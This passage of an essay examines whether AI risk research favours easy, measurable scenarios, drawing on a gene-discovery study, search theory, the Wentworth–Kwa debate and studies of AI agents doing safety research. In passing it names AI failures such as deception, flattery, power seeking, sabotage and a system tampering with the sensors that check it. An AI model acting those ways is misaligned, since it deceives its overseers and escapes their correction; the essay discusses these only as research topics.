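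By contrast, early studies of Gardner syndrome, which causes growths in the colon, found only weak leads, so researchers searched more widely. In 1991 they identified the responsible gene, APC, eight years before researchers found the one for Tangier disease, although the two diseases had attracted similar numbers of papers.

Two diseases are too few to establish a pattern, so the researchers used DisGeNET, a database of published links between genes and diseases. Their sample covers 5,519 diseases from 1980 to 2019. DisGeNET scores each link by the strength of its evidence. The researchers classed the top 10% of links as breakthroughs, the next 30% as middling and the rest as weak, then sorted diseases by the best link scientists had found by 2000.

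According to the paper's abstract and introduction, diseases with a middling early find were 16 percentage points less likely to yield a later breakthrough than diseases with only weak finds, and the mean delay was 2.8 years. The paper's main regression gives smaller estimates of 10.5 percentage points and 1.7 years. When the researchers used scores from the database's first release in 2015, they got about 5 points and 0.9 years. The estimates all point in the same direction, but they differ too much to settle the size of the effect.

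After a middling find, the rate at which researchers tried new genes for that disease fell by about 24%, as the model predicts, and it had not been declining beforehand. Even among diseases that had a breakthrough by 2019, a middling early find was associated with a longer wait for the breakthrough, which suggests that the pattern is not simply due to some diseases having no better gene to find.

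Competition seemed to help here too. Among diseases with the fewest scientists, a middling find reduced the chance of a breakthrough by 16.5 percentage points. The researchers found no significant effect among diseases with the most scientists, but that estimate is so imprecise that the effect could be just as large.

Diseases with middling early finds might still differ from the others in ways that the database doesn't record. Hoelzemann and colleagues tried to rule this out with an instrumental variable, which is something that affects the suspected cause (here, an early middling find) and affects the outcome only through that cause. If the outcome changes along with the instrument, the suspected cause is probably responsible.

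Their instrumental variable relies on laboratory mice. Many human genes have a counterpart in mice, which makes them cheaper to study, and papers on these genes appeared 2.6 years earlier on average. The share of these genes that happen to be middling leads varies by disease. Tangier disease has 27 candidate genes with mouse counterparts, and 7 of them are middling, including APOA1. Gardner syndrome has 23, of which only 2 are middling. Researchers who began with genes that have mouse counterparts were therefore more likely to find a distracting lead for Tangier disease.

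Across the whole sample, a larger share of middling genes among the convenient ones made an early middling finding more likely and a breakthrough less likely. This method gives far larger estimates: a 60-percentage-point reduction in the chance of a breakthrough and a delay of 15.9 years. These estimates aren't comparable with the earlier figures because the comparison group now includes diseases that already had a breakthrough by 2000.

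The instrument may also affect the outcome in another way. If most of a disease's convenient genes are middling, the disease may have fewer excellent genes to find, which would delay a breakthrough wherever scientists looked. The scores are also imperfect, because DisGeNET raises a gene's score when there is evidence from mice or rats and when more papers discuss it, so a high score partly reflects attention. The study makes it plausible that a fairly good lead can narrow a scientific search, but its estimates of the damage are rough.

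### How well the model fits AI risk research

The model's main lesson for AI risk research is that a field can neglect important work even when everyone in it knows the work is important. For example, a doctoral student might have to choose between two projects. She could run a familiar kind of test on a new language model, which will almost certainly give her a publishable paper, or spend two years trying to define a measure of human influence over governments. The second project will probably fail, but if it works, hundreds of people could use the measure. She may believe that the second project matters more and still sensibly choose the first. Warning her about the streetlight effect wouldn't change her choice, because she already understands the problem.

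This comparison is reasonable for several reasons. Published results are open to everyone, and those who follow a discovery often do nearly as well as those who made it. Hoelzemann and colleagues cite a finding that follow-up projects in science get about 79% as many citations as similar projects that came first. AI safety researchers also have familiar tools to return to, since 93.8% of the safety papers counted in *Whose Safety?* rely on automated metrics.

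But the agents in the model crowd together for a different reason than the drunk in the joke searches under the streetlight. The light makes his search easier but doesn't indicate where his keys are. In the model, every project is equally easy to try, and the agents crowd around one because they know it gives fairly good results. Critics who say that researchers choose clean scenarios because these are easier to model are describing the drunk's reason, and the model doesn't directly support their claim.

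The research on mouse genes suggests how the two attractions can work together. Scientists studied those genes first because doing so was easy, and when they found a middling lead, it discouraged them from looking further. Something similar could happen in AI research. A simulated company network is easy to build, the first experiments on it might give fairly interesting results, and other researchers might then keep refining those experiments instead of looking for new dangers. This is only a possibility so far, and showing that it has happened would take evidence about how researchers chose their topics.

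Payoffs are harder to translate to AI risk research, because everyone in the model knows exactly what a project is worth after it has been tried once. Nobody can observe how much a paper on AI sabotage reduced the chance of a catastrophe, although its author can see how reviewers and employers received it. A "middling payoff" in AI risk research therefore has to mean a moderate benefit to the researcher, and how closely such benefits correspond to danger depends on how the field hires and funds people.

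The agents also want to find one excellent project and then all move to it. That would be a poor way to study risk, because finding the worst danger doesn't remove the others. If researchers established that sudden takeover was the most likely route to catastrophe and all switched to studying it, misuse and gradual disempowerment would be as dangerous as before, and nobody would be studying them.

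The joke is an imperfect analogy for AI risk research, because the drunk knows he lost his keys in the park, while researchers don't know where the greatest danger lies. The Universe of Disco's *Looking under the lamppost* (2023) points out that it makes sense for someone who doesn't know where to look to start under the lamp and be ready to move on.

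## When easy searching is the right choice

AI risk researchers can also defend starting with the scenarios that are easiest to study on the grounds that their time is limited. A year spent on a problem they can solve may do more good than ten years on one they can't. If so, they may be right to prefer tractable scenarios even when the neglected ones are more dangerous.

### The art of the soluble

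The Nobel Prize-winning biologist Peter Medawar called research "the art of the soluble" in 1967. "Good scientists study the most important problems they think they can solve," he wrote, in a passage that Taylor (1991) quotes in *Proper Studies and the Art of the Soluble*. Medawar argued that nobody admires a scientist for failing at a problem beyond his competence, and that a scientist's job is to solve problems, not merely to grapple with them. He thought this explained why some of the most important problems in biology were not yet on anyone's agenda.

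But Medawar didn't recommend easy problems for their own sake. He warned that "dull or piffling problems yield dull or piffling answers" (Today in Science History, *Sir Peter B. Medawar Quotes on Scientist*).

The mathematician Richard Hamming went further and made ease part of what "important" means. In a passage that *The Hamming Question* reproduces, he says that he and his colleagues never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, although success would have brought a Nobel Prize and any sum of money. He says these were not important problems "because we do not have an attack". He thought the average scientist failed even this lenient standard by spending almost all his time on problems that he himself believed were unimportant and wouldn't lead to important ones.

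Hamming's definition suits discoveries better than dangers. If physicists ignore antigravity, nobody is worse off than before. But a gradual loss of human influence could be catastrophic even if nobody has a way to study it. A researcher can use the definition to decide what to work on this year, but using it to estimate the total risk would leave out every danger that nobody knows how to attack.

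### When to leave the lamp

In a simple case, a scientist can use search theory to calculate exactly how much importance to give up for a better chance of success, which Medawar's advice leaves open. The mathematician Bernard Koopman developed the theory for the US Navy during the Second World War, when aircraft hunting submarines had far too few flying hours to cover the ocean. Lawrence Stone later wrote a standard textbook on it.

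Suppose that a place holds the lost object with probability p, and that someone searching there would come across it at a rate of w per hour if it were there. After t hours, the chance of having missed an object that is there is e^(−wt). The chance of having found it there is therefore p(1 − e^(−wt)), and the chance gained per extra hour of searching is:

p × w × e^(−wt)

The searcher should spend the next minute wherever it has the greatest chance of finding the object. That chance is high in places that are likely to hold the object and easy to search, and it falls as the search of a place goes on.

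Say there is a 10% chance that the keys are under the lamp, where w is 1, and a 90% chance that they are in the dark park, where w is 0.05. The starting values are 0.1 for the lamp and 0.045 for the park, so he should begin under the lamp even though the keys are nine times as likely to be in the park. The lamp's value falls to 0.045 after ln(0.1/0.045) hours, or about 48 minutes. From then on he should keep the two values equal, which means spending about 95% of his time in the park and the rest under the lamp.

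| Plan | Chance of success within 1 hour | Within 10 hours | Within 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay under the lamp | 6.3% | 10% | 10% |
| Search only the park | 4.4% | 35% | 78% |
| Go where the value is greatest | 6.4% | 39% | 85% |

For the first 48 minutes, a passer-by couldn't tell the best searcher from the one who will never leave the lamp, because both are looking under it. For the same reason, a count of what AI safety researchers study in one year is weak evidence of bias. Stronger evidence would be that they keep studying the same topics after the returns have fallen.

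The calculation also shows that a failed search in the dark is only weak evidence that there is nothing there. If an hour's search of the park fails, the chance that the keys are in the park falls only from 90% to 89.5%, whereas a failed hour under the lamp cuts the chance that they are under the lamp from 10% to 3.9%. A researcher who gets nowhere after a few months on a hard topic therefore has little reason to conclude that there was nothing to find.

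Researchers have to estimate p and w, and small errors can change the decision. If w in the park were 0.12 instead of 0.05, the searcher should start in the park. Someone who would rather stay in the light can easily underestimate w there.

### Fetching a torch

The formula treats the park as permanently dark, but researchers can build methods that make a subject easier to study. Suppose the searcher can spend two hours fetching a torch that raises w in the park from 0.05 to 0.5. His chance of finding the keys within ten hours, including the trip, rises from 39% to 94%, and he would be ahead about 17 minutes after getting back. The shop might be closed, but a wasted trip would lower his ten-hour chance only to 33%, so the trip is worth making if he has better than about a one-in-ten chance of getting a torch.

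If he had only two hours to search, the torch would be useless. People who expect dangerous AI very soon therefore have a reason to use existing methods, while people who expect it later have a reason to build new ones. They can disagree about which research to do even if they agree about where the danger lies.

The man with the torch also keeps the whole benefit of his trip, whereas a researcher who builds a new method shares the benefit with everyone who later uses it. In *A Quest for Knowledge*, Carnehl and Schneider (2021) quote Medawar's advice and model what happens when researchers choose questions for their own benefit. They arrange all questions along a line where neighbouring questions have similar answers, so each known answer helps people guess the ones nearby.

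Uncertainty grows with distance beyond the last known answer. A question two steps out has a variance (a measure of uncertainty) of 2. If someone then answers the question four steps out, the first question's variance drops to 1 because it now has a known answer on each side. The distant answer may be of little use at first, but it makes the questions in between easier to answer.

Researchers in the model get no reward for helping their successors in this way, so they choose questions too close to what they already know. Carnehl and Schneider find that a patient funder should sometimes pay for a "moonshot", a question further from existing knowledge than anyone would choose for immediate benefit, provided that the cost of research is neither very low nor very high. However, the model greatly simplifies science by placing all questions on a single line.

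*Exploit or Explore?*, a study of structural biology labs, finds that real labs do consider the future value of exploring. In its simulations, labs that never explored produced substantially less work and received substantially fewer citations. These results are compatible with the model, since a lab can use what it learns in its own next project. A lab has less reason to explore when the benefits would go mainly to others.

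### Alternatives, parts and steps

Finding the keys under the lamp or in the park ends the search, but many projects have several parts that must all succeed. In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt says he used to do the easy parts of such projects first. Often he then found a fundamental obstacle in the hard part and had to scrap the whole plan, including the parts he had finished.

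Steinhardt's rule is to start with whatever yields the most information per unit of time. Suppose a project needs both an easy task, which takes 30 minutes and has a 90% chance of success, and a hard one, which takes four hours and has a 40% chance. If the easy task comes first, there is a 10% chance that it fails and saves four hours, or 24 minutes on average. If the hard task comes first, there is a 60% chance that it fails and saves 30 minutes, or 18 minutes on average. The easy task should therefore go first. But if the hard task took only two hours, starting with the easy one would save just 12 minutes on average, and the hard task should go first.

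This assumes that a task reveals its failure only at the end. If failure can show itself at any moment, Steinhardt compares failure rates:

failure rate = −ln(probability of success) / time

The easy task has a failure rate of about 0.21 per hour and the hard one about 0.23, so the hard one now goes first by a small margin. In another of his examples, a familiar task takes 12 hours with a 90% chance of success and an unfamiliar one takes two hours with a 65% chance, so the unfamiliar task's hourly failure rate is about 25 times as high.

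A researcher choosing among alternative solutions should start with the one likely to succeed soonest, but if a solution has several necessary parts, she should start with the part where failure would come soonest. If several safeguards could each prevent an AI takeover, it makes sense to work on the easiest first. But if every safeguard depends on being able to tell whether a system is lying, and nobody can do that, improving the easy components achieves nothing. *Focus on the Hardest Part First* adds that easy parts with quick feedback are especially risky, because the person working on them always seems to be making progress.

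Steinhardt mainly advises doing a quick check of every part of a project before finishing any of them. Before preparing a huge dataset, for example, he would download a few thousand examples and look at some by hand. Someone who wants to measure human influence over governments could first give ten political scientists the same case histories and ask whether influence rose or fell in each. If their answers had nothing in common, she would learn within a month that her concept needed work.

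*Focus on the Hardest Part First* makes an exception for easy work that helps with the hard part or shows how hard it is. This exception matters a lot in AI safety, where researchers often justify work on today's models as a step towards controlling much more capable ones. That argument could justify almost any easy work, so researchers need a way to test it before the hard problem is solved.

Some claims can be tested now. A researcher who says that a method for reading the internal workings of a small model will carry over to larger ones can try it on a model ten times the size. She can also ask a colleague to train a hidden fault into that larger model, then see whether the method finds it. For this to be a real test, she has to say beforehand what result would count as failure. A claim that the method will eventually work on a superintelligence is much harder to check, because no superintelligence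 exists to try it on. The best available evidence is whether the method has kept working through earlier increases in capability, and whether it relies on something that a superintelligence would change, such as the system's inability to notice the test.

### The reply to Wentworth

Effective altruists, who try to work out where money and effort do the most good, commonly compare problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. In the search formula, the probability p corresponds to importance and w to tractability, and a place is neglected if t, the time already spent there, is small.

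The formula also shows that tractability doesn't always count in a topic's favour, because an easy place gets used up faster. After the first hour under the lamp, a brighter light would make the next hour less valuable, since the searcher would probably have found any keys there already. Someone who never revises a tractability score will miss this.

Neglectedness is hard to measure for another reason. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less neglected problems* points out that few people may be working on a good solution to a crowded problem, and that nobody can list the solutions no one has thought of. AI safety could likewise have too few people overall and too many working on one kind of test.

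Thomas Kwa, an alignment researcher, answered John Wentworth's complaint that most of the field avoids the hard problems. In a review posted below *The Field of AI Alignment*, he wrote that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is "actually correct prioritization by tractability". Kwa's review was part of the annual review on the forum LessWrong, and *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* lists it as one of the more interesting contributions.

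Kwa accepts that streetlighting is sometimes a problem and that AI companies have an incentive to think alignment is easy. But he doubts that the field is unusual. He cites a remark by another researcher, Leo Gao, that most work in many fields is poor, partly because of bad incentives, while a few people do good work anyway. On this view, a large amount of unhelpful research doesn't show that a field has failed. Kwa also suspects that much of the complaint reflects Wentworth's preference for the style of physics.

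Wentworth himself allows that the easy problems could be the right ones. Neither he nor Kwa estimates how much any line of work reduces the risk, so their exchange doesn't show how much of the field's easy work is justified. They seem to disagree partly about whether the problems are alternatives or necessary parts of a solution. Wentworth wants people to work on "plausible bottlenecks to humanity's survival". If he has identified real bottlenecks, Steinhardt's rule will often favour starting with them. If many partial measures can each lower the risk, Kwa has the better case, at least until the easy measures stop helping.

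### Telling prioritisation from bias

Someone who wants to know whether a research programme has chosen easy work for good reasons can ask:

1. Would the researchers change topic if they came to think another danger was five times as likely? If not, only ease is guiding them.
2. What would make them leave? They should be able to name a result, or a fall in the rate of new findings, and say whether it has happened yet.
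3. If the work is a step towards something harder, who will use it, and what test could show before then that it doesn't help?
4. Is anyone trying to make the more dangerous subject easier to study?
5. Do their estimates of total risk still include the places where they haven't looked?

Two groups might run the same sabotage tests on a simulated company network. The first planned to stop when three new models in a row produced no new kind of sabotage, and it has since moved half its staff to studying networks with many agents. The second has seen no new kind of sabotage for two years but keeps adding models because each one yields a paper. Only the first group has a good answer to the second question, even though the two groups' early publications might be identical.

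The test is harder for a whole field to pass, because the t in the formula is everyone's time added together. If a hundred people search under the lamp without duplicating each other's work, they should begin moving to the park after about half a minute. If each person reasons as though alone and stays for 48 minutes, they spend a combined 80 hours there, although a combined three hours would have given them a 95% chance of finding any keys that were there.

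## How individual choices become a bias of a whole field

No one coordinates the search for AI risks, so what the field studies depends on many separate decisions about which problem to try, whom to hire and which grants to renew. Two alignment researchers, John Wentworth and Jan Kulveit, have tried to explain how such decisions could add up to a preference for easy or familiar scenarios. Some of what they describe is about who stays in the field, which outsiders can check, but the rest is about researchers' thinking, which is much harder to check.

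### Who stays in the field

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth imagines two newcomers with similar training. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. Bob works on debate, a method in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Alice learns why her problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob gets small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Anyone can see that he has produced something, but it is very hard to tell whether his work makes a catastrophe less likely.

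Wentworth gives no numbers, but a calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose equal numbers of people start on an easy topic and a hard one. Each year, someone on the easy topic has an 80% chance of producing something visible, and someone on the hard topic has a 20% chance. Anyone who produces nothing visible in a given year leaves. After three years, 51% of those who started on the easy topic remain, compared with 0.8% on the hard one, a ratio of 64 to 1.

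If the same number of newcomers join every year, the ratio in the field as a whole settles at only about four to one in favor of the easy topic, because there are always recent arrivals whom nobody has judged yet. But almost all of the experienced members, who review grants and supervise students, work on the easy topic.

Nobody in this example prefers easy problems, and the imbalance depends heavily on when funders ask for results. If they waited three years, 99% of the people on the easy topic and 49% of those on the hard one would have results, a ratio of about 2 to 1.

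AI safety does have short timetables. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, a large training programme for new AI safety researchers, says in *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies* that newcomers shouldn't feel pushed into writing competitive grant applications so early. He would like some of them to explore for a year or two "without 6-month grant timelines looming over them". Visible output also counts. Under the heading of research success, the *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that 75% of scholars published a paper, a forum post or some code. Alice would have counted towards that 75% only if she had written up why her problem was hard. This evidence doesn't show how often funders drop people like her. Finding that out would require records of rejected and expired grants.

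Alice leaves a clean problem that nobody knows how to solve and takes a job in governance, which is messier. Selection for visible output therefore favours whatever yields results by the next deadline, which isn't always a clean subject.

### A dispute about recruits

Wentworth mostly blames recruitment. He says that most newcomers have come from effective altruism clubs at universities, and that these fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates lack the skill to make progress on the hardest problems. He puts the necessary skill at roughly the level of a physics postdoc, though he has only an undergraduate degree himself. He proposes recruiting people at that level and keeping them in a mostly separate community, where others would reward progress on hard problems.

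Kidd replied that, from MATS's perspective, the description of recruits "seems quite wrong". Of 90 scholars in the summer of 2024, 12 had finished a doctorate and 11 were working on one. Kidd's slides for a talk, *AI Safety Fieldbuilding*, describe the median scholar in one cohort as a 26-year-old master's student. These figures show that Wentworth was wrong about how far along the recruits are, at least in one large programme. They don't refute his claim about skill, since most of the scholars had much less training than a physics postdoc.

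But Wentworth has little evidence for that claim either. He told Kidd that the most competent participants seemed to be at PIBBSS, a smaller programme that mainly supports basic research. When Kidd asked for evidence, Wentworth said his main measure was "How smart do these people seem when I talk to them". He suggested comparing standardised test scores across research areas, but MATS doesn't collect them, and many applicants get full marks on the tests it does use.

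Kidd thinks some areas attract more money and interest than theory does because of differences in worldview and in how clearly a topic's scope is defined. He doesn't accept that a lack of skill is the main reason. A clear scope makes a topic easier to work on, so his explanation partly supports premise 1, that ease partly determines what researchers analyse.

### Which views companies adopt

Wentworth also tells a story about selection among ideas. A chief executive called Sam wants to win the race to AGI and needs a safety strategy. He consults two respected thinkers, Eliezer and Paul. Eliezer thinks alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing. Paul's view can be loosely read as saying that racing is sometimes good. Sam makes Paul's view official, and the version that spreads through his company is even more favorable to racing than Paul's own. The names match those of Sam Altman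 of OpenAI and the alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, though Wentworth says he chose them for no particular reason.

The executive in this story chooses a view because it suits his company, not because it is easy to study. These two motives can conflict. A company might avoid a simple test it could run in an afternoon because the result could delay a product.

*What just happened?*, an essay by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, describes one real example, WebGPT, a system that let a language model browse the web. The author remembers a colleague presenting it as alignment work, on the grounds that a model that could look things up would be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project, and WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT.

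The essay also complicates Wentworth's story. As the author understands it, Christiano opposed the push for larger language models inside OpenAI. The author thinks events have supported Christiano's forecast that progress towards superintelligence would be slower than Yudkowsky expected. A view that is convenient for a company can still be correct, so its convenience alone is no reason to reject it.

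The essay's best evidence of bias comes from its author, who reread an old post criticising the field's reluctance to challenge AI companies and found that they had voted strongly against it, probably out of fear that the alignment community would alienate OpenAI. This is one person's memory of one vote, but people can usually report their own fears more reliably than they can guess at other people's.

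### What economists have measured

Medicine offers stronger evidence that incentives can skew research. Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, studied trials of cancer treatments. A company usually has to show that its drug helps patients live longer. This may take only a short trial if patients have an advanced cancer that kills quickly, but if they have an early cancer, the company may have to wait many years for enough deaths to compare, while its patent runs down.

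The three economists combined a US registry of cancer trials with survival rates for different types and stages of cancer. They found fewer trials for the cancers that patients survive longer. This could mean that companies put the sickest patients first, so the economists also looked at blood cancers, where researchers can often measure blood counts and bone marrow samples instead of survival. Companies didn't neglect longer-lived patients with these cancers in the same way. Publicly funded trials also favored quick results less than company-funded ones did.

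One estimate is that US patients diagnosed in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of delays in getting treatments to market. The figure depends on how productive trials that were never run would have been, which nobody can observe.

This comes close to testing premise 1 directly, because the comparison with blood cancers separates the speed of measurement from the seriousness of the disease. It is less clear how far the result applies to AI safety, where patents rarely matter. But a researcher with a six-month grant has a similar reason to avoid questions that take ten years to answer. The blood cancer results also suggest a remedy, since a trusted early measure can draw research towards slow problems. An agreed early sign of declining human influence might do the same for gradual disempowerment. A poor one would make things worse, because researchers would improve the measure without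 reducing the danger.

Kyle Myers (2020) found in *The Elasticity of Science* that it takes substantial funding to persuade established scientists to change direction even slightly. The US National Institutes of Health sometimes offers grants for work on a topic it specifies. Myers measured how similar these topics were to scientists' earlier work, and estimated how that similarity and the money on offer affected who applied. The scientists who pursued these grants tended to be more productive, however, which may have more than covered the extra cost.

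A field's choice of topics can therefore outlast the beliefs that led to it. Suppose every specialist in testing language models became convinced that institutional decline was the greater danger. Most of them might still be testing language models five years later, because switching would require them to learn political science. An observer who saw only their publications could easily think they were refusing to face the problem, when they were held back by the need to retrain.

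### Flinching and shell games

Wentworth thinks selection is only part of the explanation, because he sees newcomers turn to easy problems before anyone has judged their work. His example is Carol, who is also studying how to get an AI system to report what it knows. She notices that a system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, and that in extreme cases this would make a problem undetectable. She wonders whether a solution could work without accurate sensors, but she sees nowhere to start and goes back to something easier within seconds.

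Wentworth calls this flinching, and he thinks Carol finds her reasons afterwards. She may say that the problem is impossible without some simplifying assumption, that an easier version will still be useful, or that near-future AI systems will solve the rest. He thinks that most often she doesn't consider the matter at all, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

Wentworth has one piece of evidence beyond his own observations. At a workshop, people had to plan complete solutions to levels of the puzzle game *Baba Is You* before making a move. He reports that they apparently made Carol's first excuse very reliably, by adding an assumption and then saying that the level was impossible without it. The organiser can be certain that these players are wrong, because a puzzle's designer makes sure that it has a solution, but nobody can be certain that Carol is wrong.

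Jan Kulveit, first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, described similar reactions in February 2025, after a year and a half of conversations about the scenario. He presented this as his own subjective account rather than one agreed with his co-authors, though he sometimes found that they had noticed similar patterns.

Kulveit called one reaction a "shell game", after the street trick in which a ball seems to move from cup to cup. When he said automation could take away people's economic power, his listeners often answered that the state would redistribute the wealth. When he said that a state with less need for workers and taxpayers might also care less about them, they appealed to culture and democratic institutions. If he questioned those, they went back to the economy or the state.

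Each answer is reasonable on its own, but all three systems may weaken because they all depend less on people. Suppose each has a 20% chance of failing to protect people. The chance that all three fail is 0.8% if the failures are independent, but 20% if a common cause makes them fail together. Kulveit met this reaction especially often among people who specialised in one of the systems.

Others seemed to him to shy away from the argument's implications. A researcher would follow the argument about the economy, then get absorbed in whether machines would really outcompete people at giving massages instead of considering what the argument meant for the state. Some equated the scenario with a familiar one, such as a world with several competing AI systems.

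Alignment researchers often said that aligned AI systems would solve the problem later, and that without them everyone was doomed anyway. Kulveit replied that powerful companies or governments would probably build those systems, and that by then weaker AI would already have changed these institutions and their goals.

He also blamed local incentives. AI companies started out worried about technical risks, and he thought they had little to gain from a problem that their technical work might not solve. Academics would struggle to win grants for a subject that spans several disciplines, and he guessed that fewer than ten economists took it seriously. He admitted that he didn't know what was really going on.

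Some of his readers offered simpler explanations. One had read a summary, found the scenario unlikely and stopped. Another had spent 20 to 30 minutes on the paper and still found it difficult. A third suspected that most people knowingly preferred threats that seemed more real and easier to start work on. This last explanation is the same as premise 1, except that the choice is deliberate and the researchers would probably defend it.

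### What would count against a charge of flinching

Wentworth expects anyone who loses one excuse to find another quickly, which makes his charge very hard to answer. If Carol would give a reason for her choice whether she had flinched or judged correctly, an observer can't tell which she did from the fact that she gives one. She could also accuse Wentworth of preferring theory because he flinches from slow experiments that might prove him wrong. Thomas Kwa, who defended much of the field's easy work as sensible prioritisation, called this part of the post "armchair psychologizing".

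The charge would be more useful if it could be tested. A researcher's estimate of a danger shouldn't depend much on whether she has a way to study it. Someone could develop a new method for studying institutional decline and, before it had produced any results, show it to a random half of a few hundred safety researchers. All of them would then estimate the danger from institutional decline and say whether they would work on it. If those who had seen the method gave higher estimates, the ease of studying the danger would be affecting their judgement of it, as Wentworth suspects. If they gave the same estimates as the others but were more willing to work on the subject, they would be setting priorities as Kwa describes.

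Old grant applications could help to show whether flinching or selection causes the bias. If newcomers flinch, their first projects should already be mostly easy. If selection causes the bias, newcomers should start with a wide range of projects, and the range should narrow as people like Alice leave. The applications would also show whether the people who left had run out of ideas or just lacked money.

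The shell game is easier to test because it is a mistake in an argument, whatever the motive behind it. Kulveit could ask someone to write down what would keep people influential if the economy, the state and culture all needed them less. She would answer the question by naming a safeguard that doesn't rely on people being needed and explaining why it would last. If she only appeals to one system after another, she is making the mistake, even if she is calm about the subject.

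Kwa thought that Wentworth's post had a clickbait title and that the linked essays didn't adequately support its verdict on the field. He also listed several factual errors, including one about the background of MATS scholars. He pointed out that most work in many fields is poor, but this doesn't explain why weak research would gather around particular topics, as a streetlight effect predicts. Another reviewer found the idea of flinching insightful but doubted that researchers have to confront the main problem directly, since people with good judgement can also do excellent work by following their curiosity.

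For now, selection is the better-supported explanation, because it requires only short deadlines and a preference for visible results, and economists have measured similar pressures elsewhere. Flinching may well happen too, but the existing evidence can't distinguish it from honest disagreement.

### When AI systems do the research

All these pressures could change as AI takes over more of the research. Qianyue Hao and colleagues used a language model to identify AI-assisted work among 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences (*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, 2026). Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and became leaders of research projects 1.37 years earlier. But AI-assisted research covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics, apparently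 because it concentrated on topics with plentiful data.

The scientists who adopted AI may already have been unusually productive, so the tools probably don't explain all of their success. The narrowing is small, but each scientist still has a strong personal reason to adopt tools that may narrow the range of what everyone studies.

In most of those papers, AI helped people with part of their research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents do nearly all of it. The researchers chose ten failures, including deception, flattery and invented facts, and gave each one three to five tests that agents could use to score their methods. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed ways of training a small open model, tried them and shared the scores. The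 researchers withheld one further test from the agents.

On that hidden test, the agents' top method improved on the untrained model for all ten failures. Chen and colleagues also gave 28 experienced safety researchers up to eight hours each to propose ideas. For all seven failures the researchers worked on, the agents found a better method than the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for the researchers.

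The agents soon settled on a few approaches. 98% of the methods they proposed against flattery trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, and 95% of those against power seeking used a single family of techniques. Chen and colleagues trace this to the literature that the agents read. For two failures, the agents switched when another approach scored better. In two further runs, they could try only methods that another AI rated as novel. These methods did at least as well on the agents' own tests. In a separate audit that used simulated conversations, the new method was much better against power seeking and worse against flattery.

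The choice of failures matters more here than the choice of methods. Chen and colleagues picked problems with public tests partly because an agent needs a score to improve, and partly for safety, since people may not notice an agent's mistakes in work they can't easily check. They acknowledge that agents have no target when a failure is new or rare and nobody has written a test for it. Some failures might appear only after an AI system has worked for days, so each attempt to fix them would be slow.

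Automation therefore makes measurable problems much easier to work on and does little for the others. It draws more researchers to the measurable problems at first, but it also exhausts those problems sooner. If agents can finish the measurable work, people will have more time for the rest. Whether the skew grows depends on what funders pay people to do with that time. Funders could support studies of institutions or the development of measures of slow harms, but they could equally support writing more tests of the kind that agents already do well on, since those would produce visible results within hours.

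AI systems could also help choose the topics, but so far they are poor at it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. An AI wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored them again. The test used 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale and about which the researchers were strongly confident. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. With only 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, among the best models on general tests of AI agents, scored near chance.

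Models do somewhat better on research ideas in other fields, but they have trouble judging whether an idea is feasible. *Ideation Arena* (2026) compared 14 AI judges with 105 active researchers. The AI judges matched the researchers' preferences on overall quality between 60% and 73% of the time, but only three of the 14 exceeded 60% on feasibility. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) also reports larger gaps between AI and human judges on feasibility and novelty than on clarity. An AI that can't tell which projects are feasible would be unreliable at judging when an easy topic deserves priority.

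The AI companies don't seem to have handed these decisions to agents. *rTaste* (2026), another study of how well agents choose experiments, cites a risk assessment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR looked at agents inside four leading AI companies and found no evidence that any of the companies relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

Human experts aren't reliable judges of proposals either. Before their discussions, the researchers in the *TASTE* study agreed only 53% of the time. Funders who get such inconsistent advice have an understandable reason to look at visible output instead, which helps Bob and hurts Alice. Better AI judges might give them an alternative, but *TASTE* scores a model by its agreement with experienced safety researchers, so a model with a perfect score could share any bias those researchers have.

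## Counting what cannot be calculated as zero: cases from other fields

Premise 3 of the charge against AI risk research is that people treat the scenarios they have analysed as most of the risk. This can happen without anyone deciding that the other scenarios are harmless, because leaving a danger out of a sum when nobody can calculate it has the same effect as counting it as zero.

In *The Pretence of Knowledge*, his Nobel lecture in economics, Friedrich Hayek (1974) argued that economists make a similar mistake. Physicists can usually measure whatever is important in their theories, while economists often treat something as important because they can measure it. He said they ignore many other facts about markets, which they know only roughly, because they have no figures for them.

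Hayek's example was unemployment. Economists had data showing that employment rose with total spending, so they advised governments to keep spending high. Hayek thought the main cause was a mismatch between the goods people wanted and the industries where workers were. Nobody could measure the mismatch, because nobody knew which wages and prices would remove it. A false theory could therefore have better evidence than a true one.

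The example works only if Hayek was right about unemployment, which his lecture doesn't establish. A factor that nobody can measure may be unimportant. Cases where someone later estimated the missing factor, or its effects became apparent, are more informative.

### Fire in nuclear war plans

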